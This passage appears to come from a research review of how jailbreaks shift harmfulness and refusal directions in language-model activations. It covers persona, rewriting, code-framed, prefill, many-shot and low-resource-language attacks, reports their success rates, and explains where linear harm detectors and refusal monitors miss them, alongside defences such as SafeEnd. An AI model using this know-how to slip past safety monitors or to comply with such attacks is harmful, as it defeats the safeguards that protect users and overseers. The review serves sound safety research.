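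A detector can still fail when retention at the request is high. Retention compares harmful and harmless requests inside the same wrapper, so any shift that affects both equally cancels out. In the toy model, plain harmful prompts average (3, 1), harmless ones average (−1, 1) and the threshold is 1. Suppose a wrapper lowers the first coordinate of every prompt by 3. The averages become (0, 1) and (−4, 1). Their difference is still (4, 0), so retention is exactly 1, but the average harmful prompt now falls below the threshold. A developer could fix this by setting a separate threshold for role-play, but would first need to know how role-play changes the scores.

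### Three attacks measured on both directions

Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *HARC*, compared persona, rewriting and code attacks on the same two directions. Their paper proposes a fine-tuning method that ties harmfulness and refusal together, and the measurements serve to motivate it. They computed the harmfulness and refusal directions from 300 harmful requests in AdvBench, a public test set, and 300 ordinary ones from UltraChat, a collection of conversations. They then projected successful jailbreaks onto both directions. In Llama-3.1-8B, at layer 27 of 32, the three attacks looked quite different:

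| Attack | Harmfulness at the end of the instruction | Refusal at the template | Harm signal during the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAN (persona) | High | Suppressed | Strong |
| PAIR (iterative rewriting) | Negative | Active | Strong |
| CodeAttack (code framing) | Near zero | Suppressed | Moderate |

The persona result matches findings by Zhao and colleagues on some jailbreaks and by Chowdhury and colleagues on role-play. The rewriting result is the opposite of the persona result, and it also conflicts with the claim in Chua and colleagues' own list of contributions that "successful attacks suppress the refusal direction during prompt encoding". In their abstract, they write that jailbreaks suppress either refusal or harmfulness, which fits the data better.

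If the rewriting result is right, a model can answer a prompt even when its refusal direction is active. The choice of layer may partly explain this. Layer 27 is one of the late layers that Arditi and colleagues excluded from their search, and a direction in those layers may only promote particular words. A stronger push towards answering could also outweigh a moderately active refusal signal.

Yu and colleagues, by contrast, found that a rewriting attack moved activations against their refusal feature in Llama-3-8B. They measured that feature at the end of the user's turn. If it mostly tracks harmfulness, both results can be right, because rewriting would lower the harmfulness signal but leave the refusal signal at the template partly in place.

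Chua and colleagues suggest that rewritten requests resemble educational or safety-minded questions. On Llama, the harmfulness projection of these requests was negative in nearly all layers and lower than that of benign prompts. The low projection could be partly appropriate. A rewriting attack replaces the original wording, and the milder text may itself be less harmful, even if the answer it draws out is not.

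The two attacks had opposite profiles in Llama, but the pattern is less clear in Qwen-2.5-7B. Both the persona and the rewriting attack had moderate to high projections on both directions in Qwen, with the persona prompts closer to ordinary harmful ones. Chua and colleagues contradict this elsewhere, saying that rewriting makes the harmfulness projection negative in both models. They used changes in projection at a single layer for one analysis and average cosine similarities across layers for the other, so the two may have different zero points. Until someone resolves this, the rewriting result is best treated as a finding about Llama alone.

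Only the code-framed attack gave the same result in both models. Its activations at the end of the prompt overlapped with those of benign requests. A detector that uses the harmfulness direction should therefore catch persona attacks in Llama but miss code-framed requests in both models. Adding a check on the refusal direction might catch the rewritten requests in Llama but would not catch code-framed requests.

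### The harm signal during the answer

A detector can also read activations while the model writes its answer. Chua and colleagues computed new directions from activations averaged over the first 32 tokens of a reply. The model otherwise refused, so they removed its refusal direction to get harmful answers. The new harmfulness direction points from benign answers to harmful ones, and the new refusal direction from harmful answers to refusals.

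In Llama and Qwen, answers to the persona and rewriting attacks had strong projections on the new harmfulness direction, similar to those for plain harmful requests. This was true even for Llama's answers to rewritten requests, although those requests had shown no harmfulness signal at the end of the prompt. For code-framed requests, the signal recovered only partly, with moderate values in a separate region between the benign and harmful groups. Even that separation may be slight, because Chua and colleagues say, when describing the effects of their fine-tuning, that code-framed answers remain clustered with benign ones in both models.

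They interpret the returning signal as recognition that comes too late, after the prompt has already led the model to comply. But an activation in the answer reflects the words the model has written so far. If those words describe something dangerous, we would expect a harm signal whether or not the prompt's activations had marked the request as harmful. The signal therefore doesn't show that the model had represented the harm all along. It does make a monitor on the answer useful, although some of the answer gets through first.

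The measurements may overstate how well such a monitor would work. Chua and colleagues read each group of answers at the token where its signal peaked, because different attacks show the signal at different points. In deployment, nobody would know in advance where the peak will be. If the monitor flags an answer whenever any token scores high, every benign answer also has many chances to cause a false alarm.

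The refusal results during the answer are harder to interpret. Successful persona and rewriting attacks also had high projections on the new refusal direction. That direction was built to run from harmful answers towards refusals, so harmful answers should have low projections. Reading the projection at its peak might explain the high projections if the peak falls on a brief warning or hesitation in an answer that otherwise complies. For code-framed answers in Llama, the average projection on this direction was negative in the late layers, as expected.

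### The benign side or a region of their own

A low score on a linear detector shows only that a prompt is on the benign side of a threshold. The prompt might be close to ordinary benign prompts or far from every prompt the developer has seen. A second detector could catch it only in the latter case.

In *JailbreakLens*, He, Xu and colleagues (2024) support the first possibility. They trained probes to distinguish safe from harmful prompts in five models and applied them to seven jailbreak methods. They conclude that jailbreaks shift activations towards the safe cluster. They also found that jailbreaks strengthen model components that promote agreeable words and weaken those that promote words of refusal. The size of this change correlated with the shift in the probe's score.

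Gao, Geng and colleagues (2024), in *Shaping the Safety Boundaries*, reached a different conclusion from 32,507 prompts given to Vicuna-7B. The seven attacks they tested included suffixes, iterative rewriting and a method that hides words in text art. They mapped the activation at each prompt's last token using multidimensional scaling, which reduces the number of dimensions while preserving the distances between points as closely as possible. Harmful prompts formed a compact group, while jailbreaks lay mostly outside it in separate regions. The shift began in the early layers.

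Gao and colleagues attribute the disagreement in earlier work to small samples. With 60 prompts of each type, as in one earlier study, jailbreaks appeared close to benign prompts. With 500 of each, they moved away from both benign and harmful prompts. In another comparison, most jailbreaks looked benign with 100 prompts of each type, but about half looked harmful with 5,000 harmful and 5,000 benign prompts. The larger samples undermined the view that jailbreaks simply look benign, but did not always support the same alternative. The paper is not entirely consistent, since the caption to its overview map still describes jailbreaks as moving into "the benign space".

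The two views could both be right, because a probe with two possible outputs has to assign every prompt to one of them, even a prompt that resembles neither group, like the attacked prompt at (0.5, 4) in the toy model. He and colleagues could therefore find that jailbreaks score as safe, and Gao and colleagues that they are unlike either group, from the same activations.

Gao and colleagues also claim that harmful and benign prompts overlap in most layers and that no straight boundary separates them. This claim would matter more for linear directions, but their maps are weak evidence for it. Two groups can overlap on a map with a few dimensions and still be separable by a single direction in the original space, which has thousands. The vector in *Representation Engineering* separated harmful from harmless instructions well in the larger Vicuna-13B, and Ball and colleagues also found the two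 kinds of question linearly separable. The finding that jailbreaks occupy their own regions is less affected by this problem, because groups that are far apart on such a map are usually far apart in the full space too.

Gao and colleagues pushed the activations of harmful prompts in random directions to test whether leaving the harmful region is enough to defeat refusal. The model's defence rate started above 99% and fell as the pushes grew, dropping steeply over a narrow range of distances. They call the edge of this range a safety boundary. The drop required larger pushes in later layers. However, a large random push also disturbs computations unrelated to safety, so the drop does not prove that the boundary is specific to harm.

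Their defence offers a better test. It adjusts each number x in an activation according to its distance from the layer's average μ:

x′ = α · tanh(β(x − μ)) + μ

The function tanh is nearly linear around zero and levels off at −1 and 1. With suitable values of α and β, the formula therefore barely changes activation values near the average and keeps extreme ones within α of it. It doesn't use a harmful or harmless direction. The method blocked more than 98% of jailbreaks on average and lowered general ability by less than 2%. This supports the view that jailbreaks depend on unusual activation values, although Gao and colleagues also tuned which layers to adjust, and how strongly, to block attacks.

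In the toy example, limiting the second coordinate to its ordinary range would move the attacked prompt from (0.5, 4) to (0.5, 2). Its projection would still be 0.5, below the threshold, so a linear detector would still miss it. If the model refused anyway, its later layers must have been responding to the unusual second coordinate.

### When the attacker starts the answer

Llama complied with persona prompts even though its harmfulness signal stayed strong. A prefill attack can also get a model to comply without weakening the signal in the prompt. The attacker leaves the request unchanged and writes the first few words of the model's reply, usually an agreeable opening, which the model then continues. Because these words come after the prompt, they don't change any of the prompt's activations.

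*Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (Kwon, 2026) studied this attack in four models with 1.5 to 3.8 billion parameters. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, refusals of harmful requests fell from 100% to 3%. The harmful requests that the model now answered had an average score of 0.975 on a linear probe at the last prompt token, compared with 0.055 for benign requests. In the other three models, the average for answered harmful requests was between 0.91 and 0.98. The attack was weaker in a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, which still refused 24% of harmful requests, and in a 14-billion-parameter Phi-3 model, which refused 15%.

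As Kwon points out, the attack could not have changed these scores, so finding them unchanged is not evidence of robustness. The experiment does show that a strong harm signal in the prompt isn't sufficient for refusal. The signal still has some influence when the attack is weaker. With a less effective opening, the model refused 41 of 70 harmful requests, and the probe's score predicted which ones it refused, with an AUROC of 0.63 to 0.72 depending on the layer.

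One of Kwon's controls suggests that the probe doesn't simply measure refusal, a possibility because the probe reads a template token. The model refused 59% of benign questions with alarming words, such as how to kill a computer process, but their average probe score was only 0.23. A probe that simply predicted refusal should have scored them much higher.

Kwon then tried to restore refusal in Qwen2.5-1.5B by changing activations during the attacked reply. Each change had a control, such as a random vector of the same length:

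| Change during the attack | Harmful requests refused | Refused with the control |
|---|---|---|
| Adding the harm direction | 48% | 14% |
| Same, with the direction computed from separate prompts | 42% | 13% |
| Adding the full difference between refusing and complying states | 74% | 0% |
| Blocking early attention to the attacker's opening | 24% | 1% |

Adding the harm direction therefore restored fewer than half of the refusals, and the control suggests that disturbing the model in any direction would have restored some of those. When Kwon added the direction only to the first half of the reply, which includes the attacker's opening, it restored 42% of refusals. Adding it only to the second half restored 6%, even at double strength. Adding it at every position, including the prompt, raised refusals of harmful requests to 58% but also made the model refuse 40% of benign ones.

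The vector in the third row of the table is the average difference between the model's activations when it refuses and when it complies under attack. This vector restored many more refusals than the harm direction and raised refusals of benign requests only from 12% to 18%. The harm direction thus carries only part of what the model needs to refuse. Replacing the whole activation at the start of the reply restored every refusal, whether the replacement came from harmful or benign prompts. That result therefore reflects a general disruption of the attack and is not evidence about harm.

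Kwon repeated the attention experiment on a base model with no safety training. Blocking early attention to the opening reduced the share of replies with harmful content from 64% to 25%, while the control left it at 64%. Since this model had no trained refusal for the attack to suppress, the opening seems to work mainly because language models continue a text the way it began, and safety training does not reliably override this.

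Prefill attacks cannot affect a detector that reads only the prompt, and Kwon's probe flagged every harmful request in the test set and none of the ordinary benign ones. The harmful requests used to train and test the probe all came from AdvBench. Its average score fell from 0.97 to 0.49 on harmful requests from another test set with different phrasing. Training on a wider mix of harmful requests made the probe more sensitive, but it also raised the share of benign questions that sound alarming and were flagged from 12% to 64%. Chua and colleagues also took their harmful requests from AdvBench, so some of the lost harmfulness signal in their rewriting results could come from the change in phrasing alone, rather than from the harm being disguised.

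## Many-shot prompts

A many-shot prompt places a series of invented exchanges before a harmful request. In each exchange, or "shot", a user asks for something harmful and an assistant provides it. The examples don't change the wording of the request, but like a role-play persona, they come before it and can affect the activations at its tokens.

### Success grows with the number of examples

*Many-shot Jailbreaking* (Anil, Durmus et al., 2024) named the attack and showed that it worked on Claude 2.0, GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 2 70B and Mistral 7B. On Claude 2.0, five examples did not elicit violent or deceitful content, but 256 consistently did.

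The underlying change is more gradual than those two results suggest. Anil and colleagues also measured the probability P that a model assigns to a given harmful response after n examples. On average, it followed a power law:

−log P = C · n^(−α) + K

C reflects how unlikely the response is at the start, α reflects how quickly adding examples changes that, and K is the level at which the curve flattens out. Suppose C is 16, α is 0.5 and K is 0. Then −log P is 8 after 4 examples (a probability of 0.03%), 4 after 16 (2%), 2 after 64 (14%) and 1 after 256 (37%). Every fourfold increase in examples halves −log P, but someone counting harmful answers would notice little change until the prompt had dozens of examples.

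Safety training raised C but did not reduce α, even when the training data included many-shot prompts. The attack then needed more examples to work, but adding examples still made it more effective. Models also follow power laws when they learn harmless tasks from examples in a prompt, an ability called in-context learning. Anil and colleagues therefore suspect that the attack relies on this general ability, which would make the attack hard to block without making models less useful.

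### From the harmful side to the benign side

In *Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) examined whether activations also change gradually in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. They ran equal numbers of harmful and benign prompts from standard safety benchmarks, without any examples, and used principal component analysis to map the activations in two dimensions. Harmful prompts fell on one side of the map and benign ones on the other. The researchers then placed 1, 2, 4, 8 or 16 harmful examples before a harmful request and plotted the activation at the final token on the same map.

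With one example, the activations clustered on the harmful side. With 2, 4 and 8 examples, the centre of the cluster moved progressively closer to the benign side. With 16, the activations formed a separate cluster entirely on the benign side. Both models showed this pattern. A detector with a threshold between the two original groups on this map would therefore have missed the request after 16 examples. Chen and colleagues fitted the map to ordinary prompts, so they did not choose its axes to bring out the drift.

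The paper describes the drift as near-linear, with each example adding a small, consistent displacement. But the number of examples doubles at each step, so if every example added the same displacement, the move from 8 to 16 examples would be eight times as long as the move from 1 to 2. If the clusters are instead evenly spaced, later examples add less. The paper gives no distances, so it doesn't show which is true. Even spacing would better fit *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025), which models the effect of examples as a function of the logarithm of their number.

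The paper also doesn't report which layer the activations came from, how many prompts the map was fitted to, or how much of the variation the two axes capture. Like a single direction, the map leaves out nearly all of an activation's dimensions, so it can show that an attacked prompt has lost what normally distinguishes harmful prompts, but not that the prompt has become like a benign one.

Some evidence suggests that many-shot prompts do more than shift activations along the refusal direction. *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (2026) compared these prompts with using a refusal vector to steer Llama-3.2-1B into complying. Prompts with 32 to 64 examples also overcame the model's refusals, but they produced different activations from steering. However, the comparison measured distance across all dimensions, so some of the difference may come from the long text before the request.

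Length could also explain part of the drift. In *Chain-of-Thought Hijacking* (2025), the refusal component at the last input token fell as the preceding reasoning grew longer. Chen and colleagues do not report a control that replaces the harmful exchanges with harmless ones.

Dai and Patel (2026), in *What Do Safety-Aligned LLMs Learn From Mixed Compliance Demonstrations?*, made a similar comparison for behaviour. They placed different mixtures of harmful and benign example exchanges, in all of which the assistant complied, before 1,404 harmful requests. In Llama-3.1-8B, one of the models that Chen and colleagues studied, the compliance rate depended on the share of harmful examples at every total from 4 to 128 examples, and generally rose with that share.

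Adding benign examples while keeping the number of harmful ones fixed made Llama-3.1-8B less likely to comply. According to Dai and Patel's fitted equation, 31 added benign examples would cut the odds of compliance by almost half. Neither prompt length nor a general pattern of compliance can therefore explain the attack's success on this model. Benign examples also reduced compliance in Gemma-4-31B, but had no significant effect in OLMo-3.1-32B and slightly increased compliance in GPT-OSS-20B, which largely resisted the attack.

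These results also help connect the drift to behaviour. Chen and colleagues tracked activations with up to 16 examples but measured attack success only with 32 or more. Dai and Patel show that Llama's behaviour already changes with 16 or fewer, but nobody has shown that the prompts whose activations cross to the benign side are the ones the model answers.

### The drift as temporary fine-tuning

Chen and colleagues argue that harmful examples in a prompt affect a model much as brief training on those examples would. They build on earlier mathematical work showing that a context leaves a layer's stored weights unchanged but affects its output in the same way as a small change to those weights would.

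They then treat this change as a step of gradient descent, the standard training method, which adjusts weights to make the desired answers more likely. If gᵢ is the shift in the request's activation that training on example i would cause, per unit of step size, the total shift from N examples is approximately:

shift ≈ (η/N) · (g₁ + g₂ + … + g_N)

Here η is the effective step size. The approximation assumes that activations change smoothly with the weights and that η is small enough to ignore curvature. That is a strong assumption for a drift that crosses from one group of prompts to the other.

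A larger problem is that the derivation assumes what it is meant to prove, that a prompt containing harmful examples shifts activations the way fine-tuning on them would. It defines the activation under attack as the activation after a gradient step on those examples, so the shift it calculates is the effect of fine-tuning. A direct test would be to fine-tune a model on the examples and compare the shift in its activations with the drift, but the paper does not report one. Chen and colleagues call the result a proof in the main text, but in their limitations section they call it an approximation that does not capture every detail of the model.

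The formula also doesn't predict that the drift grows with the number of examples, N, because it averages the examples' shifts instead of adding them. In the toy model, suppose that training on any one example would move the activation by (−0.25, 0). With 16 examples, the average shift is still (−0.25, 0), so the average harmful prompt moves only from (3, 1) to (2.75, 1). Adding the shifts would give (−4, 0) and move it to the harmless average of (−1, 1). The formula could predict the growth only if η grew with N. The paper's equation for ordinary fine-tuning doesn't divide its sum by N.

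*Understanding In-Context Multimodal Jailbreaks via Posterior Reweighting* (2026) offers a different explanation, for models that take images as well as text. It treats each harmful example as evidence that the conversation calls for harmful answers, and each benign example as evidence against this. So the probability of a successful jailbreak rises with the number of harmful examples and eventually levels off. Benign examples had the predicted effect in Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-4-31B, but not in the other two models that Dai and Patel tested. A steady drift is compatible with either explanation, because in both, the effect of harmful examples accumulates.

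### A defence with one added example

Chen and colleagues used their explanation to design a defence called SafeEnd. It adds one fixed exchange, in which an assistant refuses a harmful request, after the user's actual request and just before the model replies. This requires no training and no access to activations. The table shows the attack success rate of many-shot prompts on two sets of harmful requests, as judged by Llama Guard 3:

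| Model | HarmBench, no defence | HarmBench, SafeEnd | AdvBench, no defence | AdvBench, SafeEnd |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 63.5% | 4.2% | 74.8% | 4.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 39.5% | 3.5% | 43.5% | 3.8% |
| GPT-4o | 10.2% | 4.5% | 10.1% | 4.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 10.5% | 4.2% | 10.2% | 4.0% |

The paper labels these as results for 32 examples, but its test of longer prompts suggests otherwise. In that test, Qwen's rate without the defence was 22.0% at 32 examples and rose to 39.5% at 256. With SafeEnd, the rate stayed at or below about 3.5% at every length tested. The size of the improvement at 32 examples is therefore uncertain, but the defence did not weaken as the prompts grew longer.

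SafeEnd had little effect on benign requests. On XSTest, a set of safe questions that sound harmful, Llama's refusal rate rose from 9.0% to 9.2% and Qwen's from 19.3% to 19.7%. Llama's average score on seven tests of general and long-context ability fell from 33.9 to 33.6.

The position of the added exchange made a large difference. On HarmBench, attacks against Llama succeeded 58.0% of the time with the exchange at the start of the prompt, 42.5% with it in the middle of the harmful examples and 4.2% with it at the end. Anil and colleagues had also found that refusals at the start offered little protection. They put examples of refusal before a 205-example attack, a defence taken from *Jailbreak and Guard Aligned Language Models with Only Few In-Context Demonstrations* (2023), and the attack's success rate fell only from 61% to 54%. Written warnings both before and after the attack reduced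 it to 2%.

Chen and colleagues argue that one refusal can outweigh many harmful examples because safety training has taught the model to treat all harmful requests alike, so a single refusal produces a large, focused update. But the total in their formula doesn't depend on the order of the examples, so their argument cannot explain why the same refusal works much better at the end. A simpler explanation is that later examples generally influence models more than earlier ones, as Dai and Patel found.

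The paper also says that the added exchange moves the request's activation back to the safe region. The exchange cannot change activations at the request's own tokens, because those tokens come before it. SafeEnd must therefore work through later tokens, including the template tokens just before the reply. The paper reports no activations with the defence in place, so SafeEnd's success is not evidence that it reverses the drift.

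The model may simply be repeating the refusal it has just read. The low refusal rates on benign questions count against this, since those prompts ended with the same refusal. However, the benign questions apparently had no harmful examples before them, so the model may have refused the harmful prompts because of the examples and not because the final request was harmful. Testing a benign request after harmful examples would help show which caused the refusals. The tests also did not include an attacker who knew about SafeEnd and tried to get around it.

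### Harmfulness at the request itself

Chen and colleagues measured activations at the final token, which belongs to the chat template. Zhao and colleagues found that activations there reflect whether the model will refuse, so the drift may show only that the model is becoming more likely to comply. No published study appears to have measured the harmfulness direction at the last token of the instruction under a many-shot attack. Neither Zhao and colleagues nor Chua and colleagues included a many-shot attack in their measurements.

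When Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned models to accept harmful instructions, the harmfulness signal hardly changed. If many-shot prompts work like harmful fine-tuning, measurements might show that the harmfulness signal also persists at the request tokens while the refusal signal disappears at the template tokens.

Ball and colleagues included a jailbreak with only a few examples, which worked on 86% to 99% of questions in their four main models. In Vicuna 13B, this jailbreak lowered the similarity to their harmfulness vector. However, they extracted that vector at a template tag and left attacks with many examples to future work.

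Yin, Han and Li (2026) included many-shot prompts in *Robust Harmful Features Under Jailbreak Attacks*, but pooled them with optimized suffixes, rewriting and other attacks. From about 10,000 attacked prompts, they kept only those that succeeded on a request the model normally refused, which left 176 for Llama-3-8B and 378 for Llama-2-7B. They measured how much each attention head contributed to the refusal direction at the end of the instruction. The attacks suppressed some heads, mostly in early layers, and strengthened others in the middle layers.

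Yin and colleagues conclude that attacks bypass the model's safety features without erasing them. But under attack, the average size of the middle-layer contributions was 28% lower than for plain harmful requests in Llama-3 and 44% lower in Llama-2. This average ignores sign, so a head that pushes against refusal counts as much as one that pushes equally hard towards it. The study doesn't report results for each attack separately, so it can't show whether many-shot prompts leave the signal as strong as the other attacks do.

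## Other languages and encoded text

Translating a request changes its tokens but keeps its meaning, as does encoding it with a cipher or some other rule that replaces or hides the words. Neither attack requires searching for a working string or inventing a story around the request. Researchers usually extract safety directions from English prompts, so these attacks test whether a direction depends on the meaning of a request or only on the English words that normally express it.

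### One direction in fourteen languages

In *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) used Google Translate to turn English safety prompts into 13 other languages, then tested chat models on 572 harmful prompts in each language. They call a language safety-aligned if the model reliably refuses harmful requests in it.

Wang and colleagues found that removing the English refusal direction ended nearly all refusals in the other safety-aligned languages. Directions extracted from German, Chinese and Thai worked about as well, usually raising compliance with harmful prompts to around 90% or more. Adding a direction instead brought compliance close to zero in most languages. The directions were also nearly parallel, with consistently high cosine similarities at the layer and token where they were extracted.

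The method favours this last result because the researchers computed each language's direction only after discarding the harmful prompts that the model was inclined to answer. Each direction therefore describes how refused prompts differ from harmless ones.

Llama-3.1-8B complied with 82.9% of harmful prompts in Yoruba and 1.9% in English. The English refusal direction still had some effect in Yoruba, since removing it from Gemma-2-9B raised compliance from 57% to 87%. Adding it lowered compliance only to 28% in Yoruba, compared with zero in most other languages.

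These compliance rates differ from attack success rates because they include confused or useless answers, which models probably give more often in Yoruba. The researchers translated each answer into English and counted it as compliance unless WildGuard, a safety classifier, judged it a refusal. Some prompts may also have lost their harmful meaning in translation. When Wang and colleagues translated the harmful prompts back into English, the Yoruba ones scored 72 out of 100 for similarity to the originals, while those in the other languages they report scored between 82 and 91.

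### Does weaker separation explain the failures?

If the refusal direction is the same in every language, something else must explain why models refuse less often in some of them. Wang and colleagues argue that models separate harmful from harmless prompts less clearly outside English, which weakens the refusal signal. They measured the separation with the silhouette score. For each prompt, a is the average distance to prompts in its own group, b is the average distance to prompts in the other group, and the score is:

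s = (b − a) / max(a, b)

The average over all prompts is close to 1 for two tight groups that lie far apart, and close to 0 for groups that overlap. English had the highest score in all three models that they measured, as the explanation predicts. The other languages fit it less well:

| Language | Llama-3.1-8B: complied | Separation | Qwen2.5-7B: complied | Separation | Gemma-2-9B: complied | Separation |
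|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1.9% | 0.496 | 9.6% | 0.389 | 0.4% | 0.306 |
| German | 3.5% | 0.218 | 13.5% | 0.241 | 1.4% | 0.288 |
| Thai | 10.0% | 0.241 | 21.0% | 0.214 | 4.5% | 0.276 |
| Chinese | 11.9% | 0.227 | 14.9% | 0.196 | 3.1% | 0.283 |
| Korean | 29.2% | 0.253 | 23.4% | 0.223 | 7.9% | 0.287 |
| Yoruba | 82.9% | 0.317 | 74.0% | 0.288 | 56.6% | 0.230 |

Among the five non-English languages in the table, Llama complied with harmful prompts more often in languages with higher separation scores, except that Thai and Chinese are in reverse order. For example, Yoruba has a higher score than German, and Llama complied less often in German, with only 3.5% of harmful prompts. Yoruba also has the second-highest score in Qwen. It has the lowest score only in Gemma.

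Wang and colleagues noticed the odd result for Yoruba and say that its harmful prompts form a compact group, which raises the score even though the group lies close to the harmless one. Their explanation may be right, but a score that can be high for poorly separated groups is weak evidence about separation in the other languages too.

A later replication fits their explanation better. Ivanova (2026), in *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?*, added Belarusian, Bashkir and Tajik and tested the larger Qwen2.5-14B. The separation score was 0.356 in English, where the model complied with 4.9% of harmful prompts, and 0.169 in Belarusian, where it complied with 24.7%. It was below 0.1 in Yoruba, Tajik and Bashkir, where compliance ranged from 61.5% to 92.0%. The Yoruba score was 0.085, compared with the 0.288 that Wang and colleagues found in the 7-billion-parameter model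 of the same family, so a finding about one model may not hold even for a closely related model.

Ivanova's results also limit the claim that refusal directions are universal. At the layer where she extracted the English direction, only the Belarusian direction was nearly parallel to it. The Bashkir direction was almost perpendicular, although its similarity to the English one rose at later layers. Removing the English direction still raised compliance from 88% to 98% in Bashkir and from 92% to 99% in Tajik. The English direction can therefore affect refusal in a language even when that language's harmful and harmless prompts differ along another direction.

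According to Ivanova, the Bashkir and Tajik directions do not reliably affect refusal in any of the languages tested. Her results for Tajik are less clear, because removing that direction raised compliance in Belarusian from 25% to 72%, more than half of the possible increase.

### The same gap with a different threshold

A model can also separate harmful from harmless prompts perfectly well in another language and still fail to refuse. Suppose that harmful prompts in English have an average projection of 4 and harmless ones an average of 0, and that every prompt lies within 0.4 of its group's average. A developer places the threshold at 2. In a second language, all projections are lower by 2.5. In a third, harmless prompts stay where they were but harmful ones score less:

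| Invented example | Harmful average | Harmless average | Gap | Harmful prompts above 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 4 | 0 | 4 | All |
| Second language (shifted) | 1.5 | −2.5 | 4 | None |
| Third language (compressed) | 1.5 | 0 | 1.5 | None |

As with the role-play wrapper in the earlier toy example, the gap in the second language is unchanged, but the original threshold misses every harmful prompt. The AUROC is still 1, and a threshold of −0.5 would make no errors. The silhouette score cannot be used to detect the problem, because moving every prompt by the same amount does not change the distances between them.

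The model's own refusals could fail in the same way as the detector in the example if its later layers trigger a refusal only when the projection passes a roughly fixed level. That would explain how Llama could separate harmful from harmless Yoruba prompts fairly well and still answer most of the harmful ones.

### Evidence for a shift

The best evidence that such shifts occur comes from *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (Aziz, Hanif and Koto, 2026), which extended the dataset of Wang and colleagues to 23 languages and grouped the languages by their share of Common Crawl, a large archive of web text. On average, Qwen2.5-7B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B refused 87.9% of harmful prompts in the ten high-resource languages but only 43.9% in the six low-resource ones.

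Aziz and colleagues computed one direction from the ten high-resource languages and projected prompts in the other languages onto it. They call it a harmfulness direction, but they read it at the final token and chose the layer where removing it most reduced refusals, so it is closer to the refusal direction of Arditi and colleagues. It separated harmful from harmless prompts with an AUROC above 0.85 in most of the languages and far above chance in all of them, including several where the model rarely refused. Harmful prompts scored lower in low-resource languages, but a signal too weak to cause a refusal could still rank most of them above harmless ones.

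Thresholds chosen on high-resource languages often worked badly on other languages, especially in Qwen and Llama. Choosing a new threshold from one or two examples each of harmful and harmless prompts in the target language, without changing the direction, often improved the F1 score, which combines the share of harmful prompts caught with the share of flagged prompts that are harmful.

The researchers then added the direction when a classifier labelled a prompt harmful and removed it otherwise. The classifier used ten directions from the high-resource languages and 32 harmful and 32 harmless examples from the target language. Refusals of harmful prompts in the low-resource languages rose from 43.9% to 67.2%, while refusals of harmless ones rose only from 9.9% to 12.7%. Without the target-language examples, the method made Llama refuse less selectively than it did with no intervention.

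Even with this improvement, the models did not refuse about a third of harmful prompts, and the reasons differed between models. In Gemma, the classifier had missed 94% of these prompts. In Qwen, it had flagged 68% of them, but the model answered even with the direction added. On those prompts, the direction worked as a detector but did not control behaviour. The researchers added the same amount in every language, so some prompts might have needed a larger addition. Their tests of different strengths support this, because refusals peaked at larger additions in low-resource languages than in high-resource ones.

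Harmful prompts score lower in these results, but it isn't clear whether the scores shifted or were compressed. A pure shift would lower the scores of harmless prompts by the same amount. The published score distributions show the drop most clearly for harmful prompts, and the paper describes projections in low-resource languages as smaller in magnitude, which sounds more like compression.

*The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages* (Oppong, Sahil and colleagues, 2026) measured how much of the English difference between harmful and harmless prompts along the English refusal direction remained in Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili. It used the same formula as the retention measure in the role-play study by Chowdhury and colleagues. If changing the language shifted harmful and harmless prompts equally, 100% of the difference would remain. For most combinations of language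 and model, less than 10% remained, and sometimes the difference was reversed. Native speakers had corrected the translations, so translation errors are an unlikely explanation. Rewriting the prompts to suit local culture had no consistent effect.

Swahili in Llama was the main exception, with the difference between harmful and harmless prompts shrinking to about 27% of its English size. It is also the closest real case to the shifted language in the example. The scores had moved down, making the raw projections negative, but the difference still pointed in a similar direction to the English one. A difference this small can still give a high AUROC if scores within each group vary little.

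The two studies are harder to reconcile for Amharic. Oppong and colleagues found a slightly negative difference in Llama and Qwen, which would normally give an AUROC below 0.5, while Aziz and colleagues found good separation. Layer choice can't explain the disagreement for Qwen, because one team used layer 15 and the other reported layer 16. The directions came from different data, and one averaged over ten languages may contain less that is specific to English than one computed from English alone. The prompts also differed. Aziz and colleagues compared blatantly harmful instructions with everyday ones from Alpaca, so part of the separation they found could reflect topic or style.

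### When the harm signal itself weakens

In *Minionese*, Ifebi, Kong and Mehrotra (2026) reduced the influence of topic and style by matching harmful prompts with harmless ones. They rewrote each of 385 harmful AdvBench prompts as a harmless one with the same structure and length, then translated both versions into 17 other languages. They divided the 18 languages, including English, into four tiers by how much training data exists for each. They tested Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Aya-Expanse-8B, which was built for multilingual use.

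Llama complied with about 8% of translated harmful prompts in the highest tier and more than 70% in the two lowest. As in the study by Wang and colleagues, an answer counted as compliance if WildGuard did not classify it as a refusal.

Linear probes trained in each language separated harmful from harmless prompts with an AUROC of at least 0.85 in the top three language tiers. The third tier includes Swahili, where Llama and Qwen complied with most harmful prompts, so probes could often still detect the harm when the model answered. The probes did worse in the lowest tier, and for Yoruba and Zulu they were close to chance in late layers. Aziz and colleagues had found Yoruba prompts separable, but they used middle layers and unmatched harmless prompts, and either difference could explain the disagreement.

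Ifebi and colleagues also searched for directions that separate the two groups in English while keeping as much separation as possible in other languages. Along the best direction they found in Qwen, the gap between the groups was 9.7 in English and averaged 5.3 in the other languages. The corresponding gaps were 6.1 and 3.8 in Aya, and 2.8 and 0.75 in Llama. In the lowest tier, the gap was close to zero in all three models. Because the search selected for gaps that carried over to other languages, an ordinary English direction would probably do worse. Compression explains these measurements better than a pure shift does, and in the lowest tier a new threshold on this direction would not help much.

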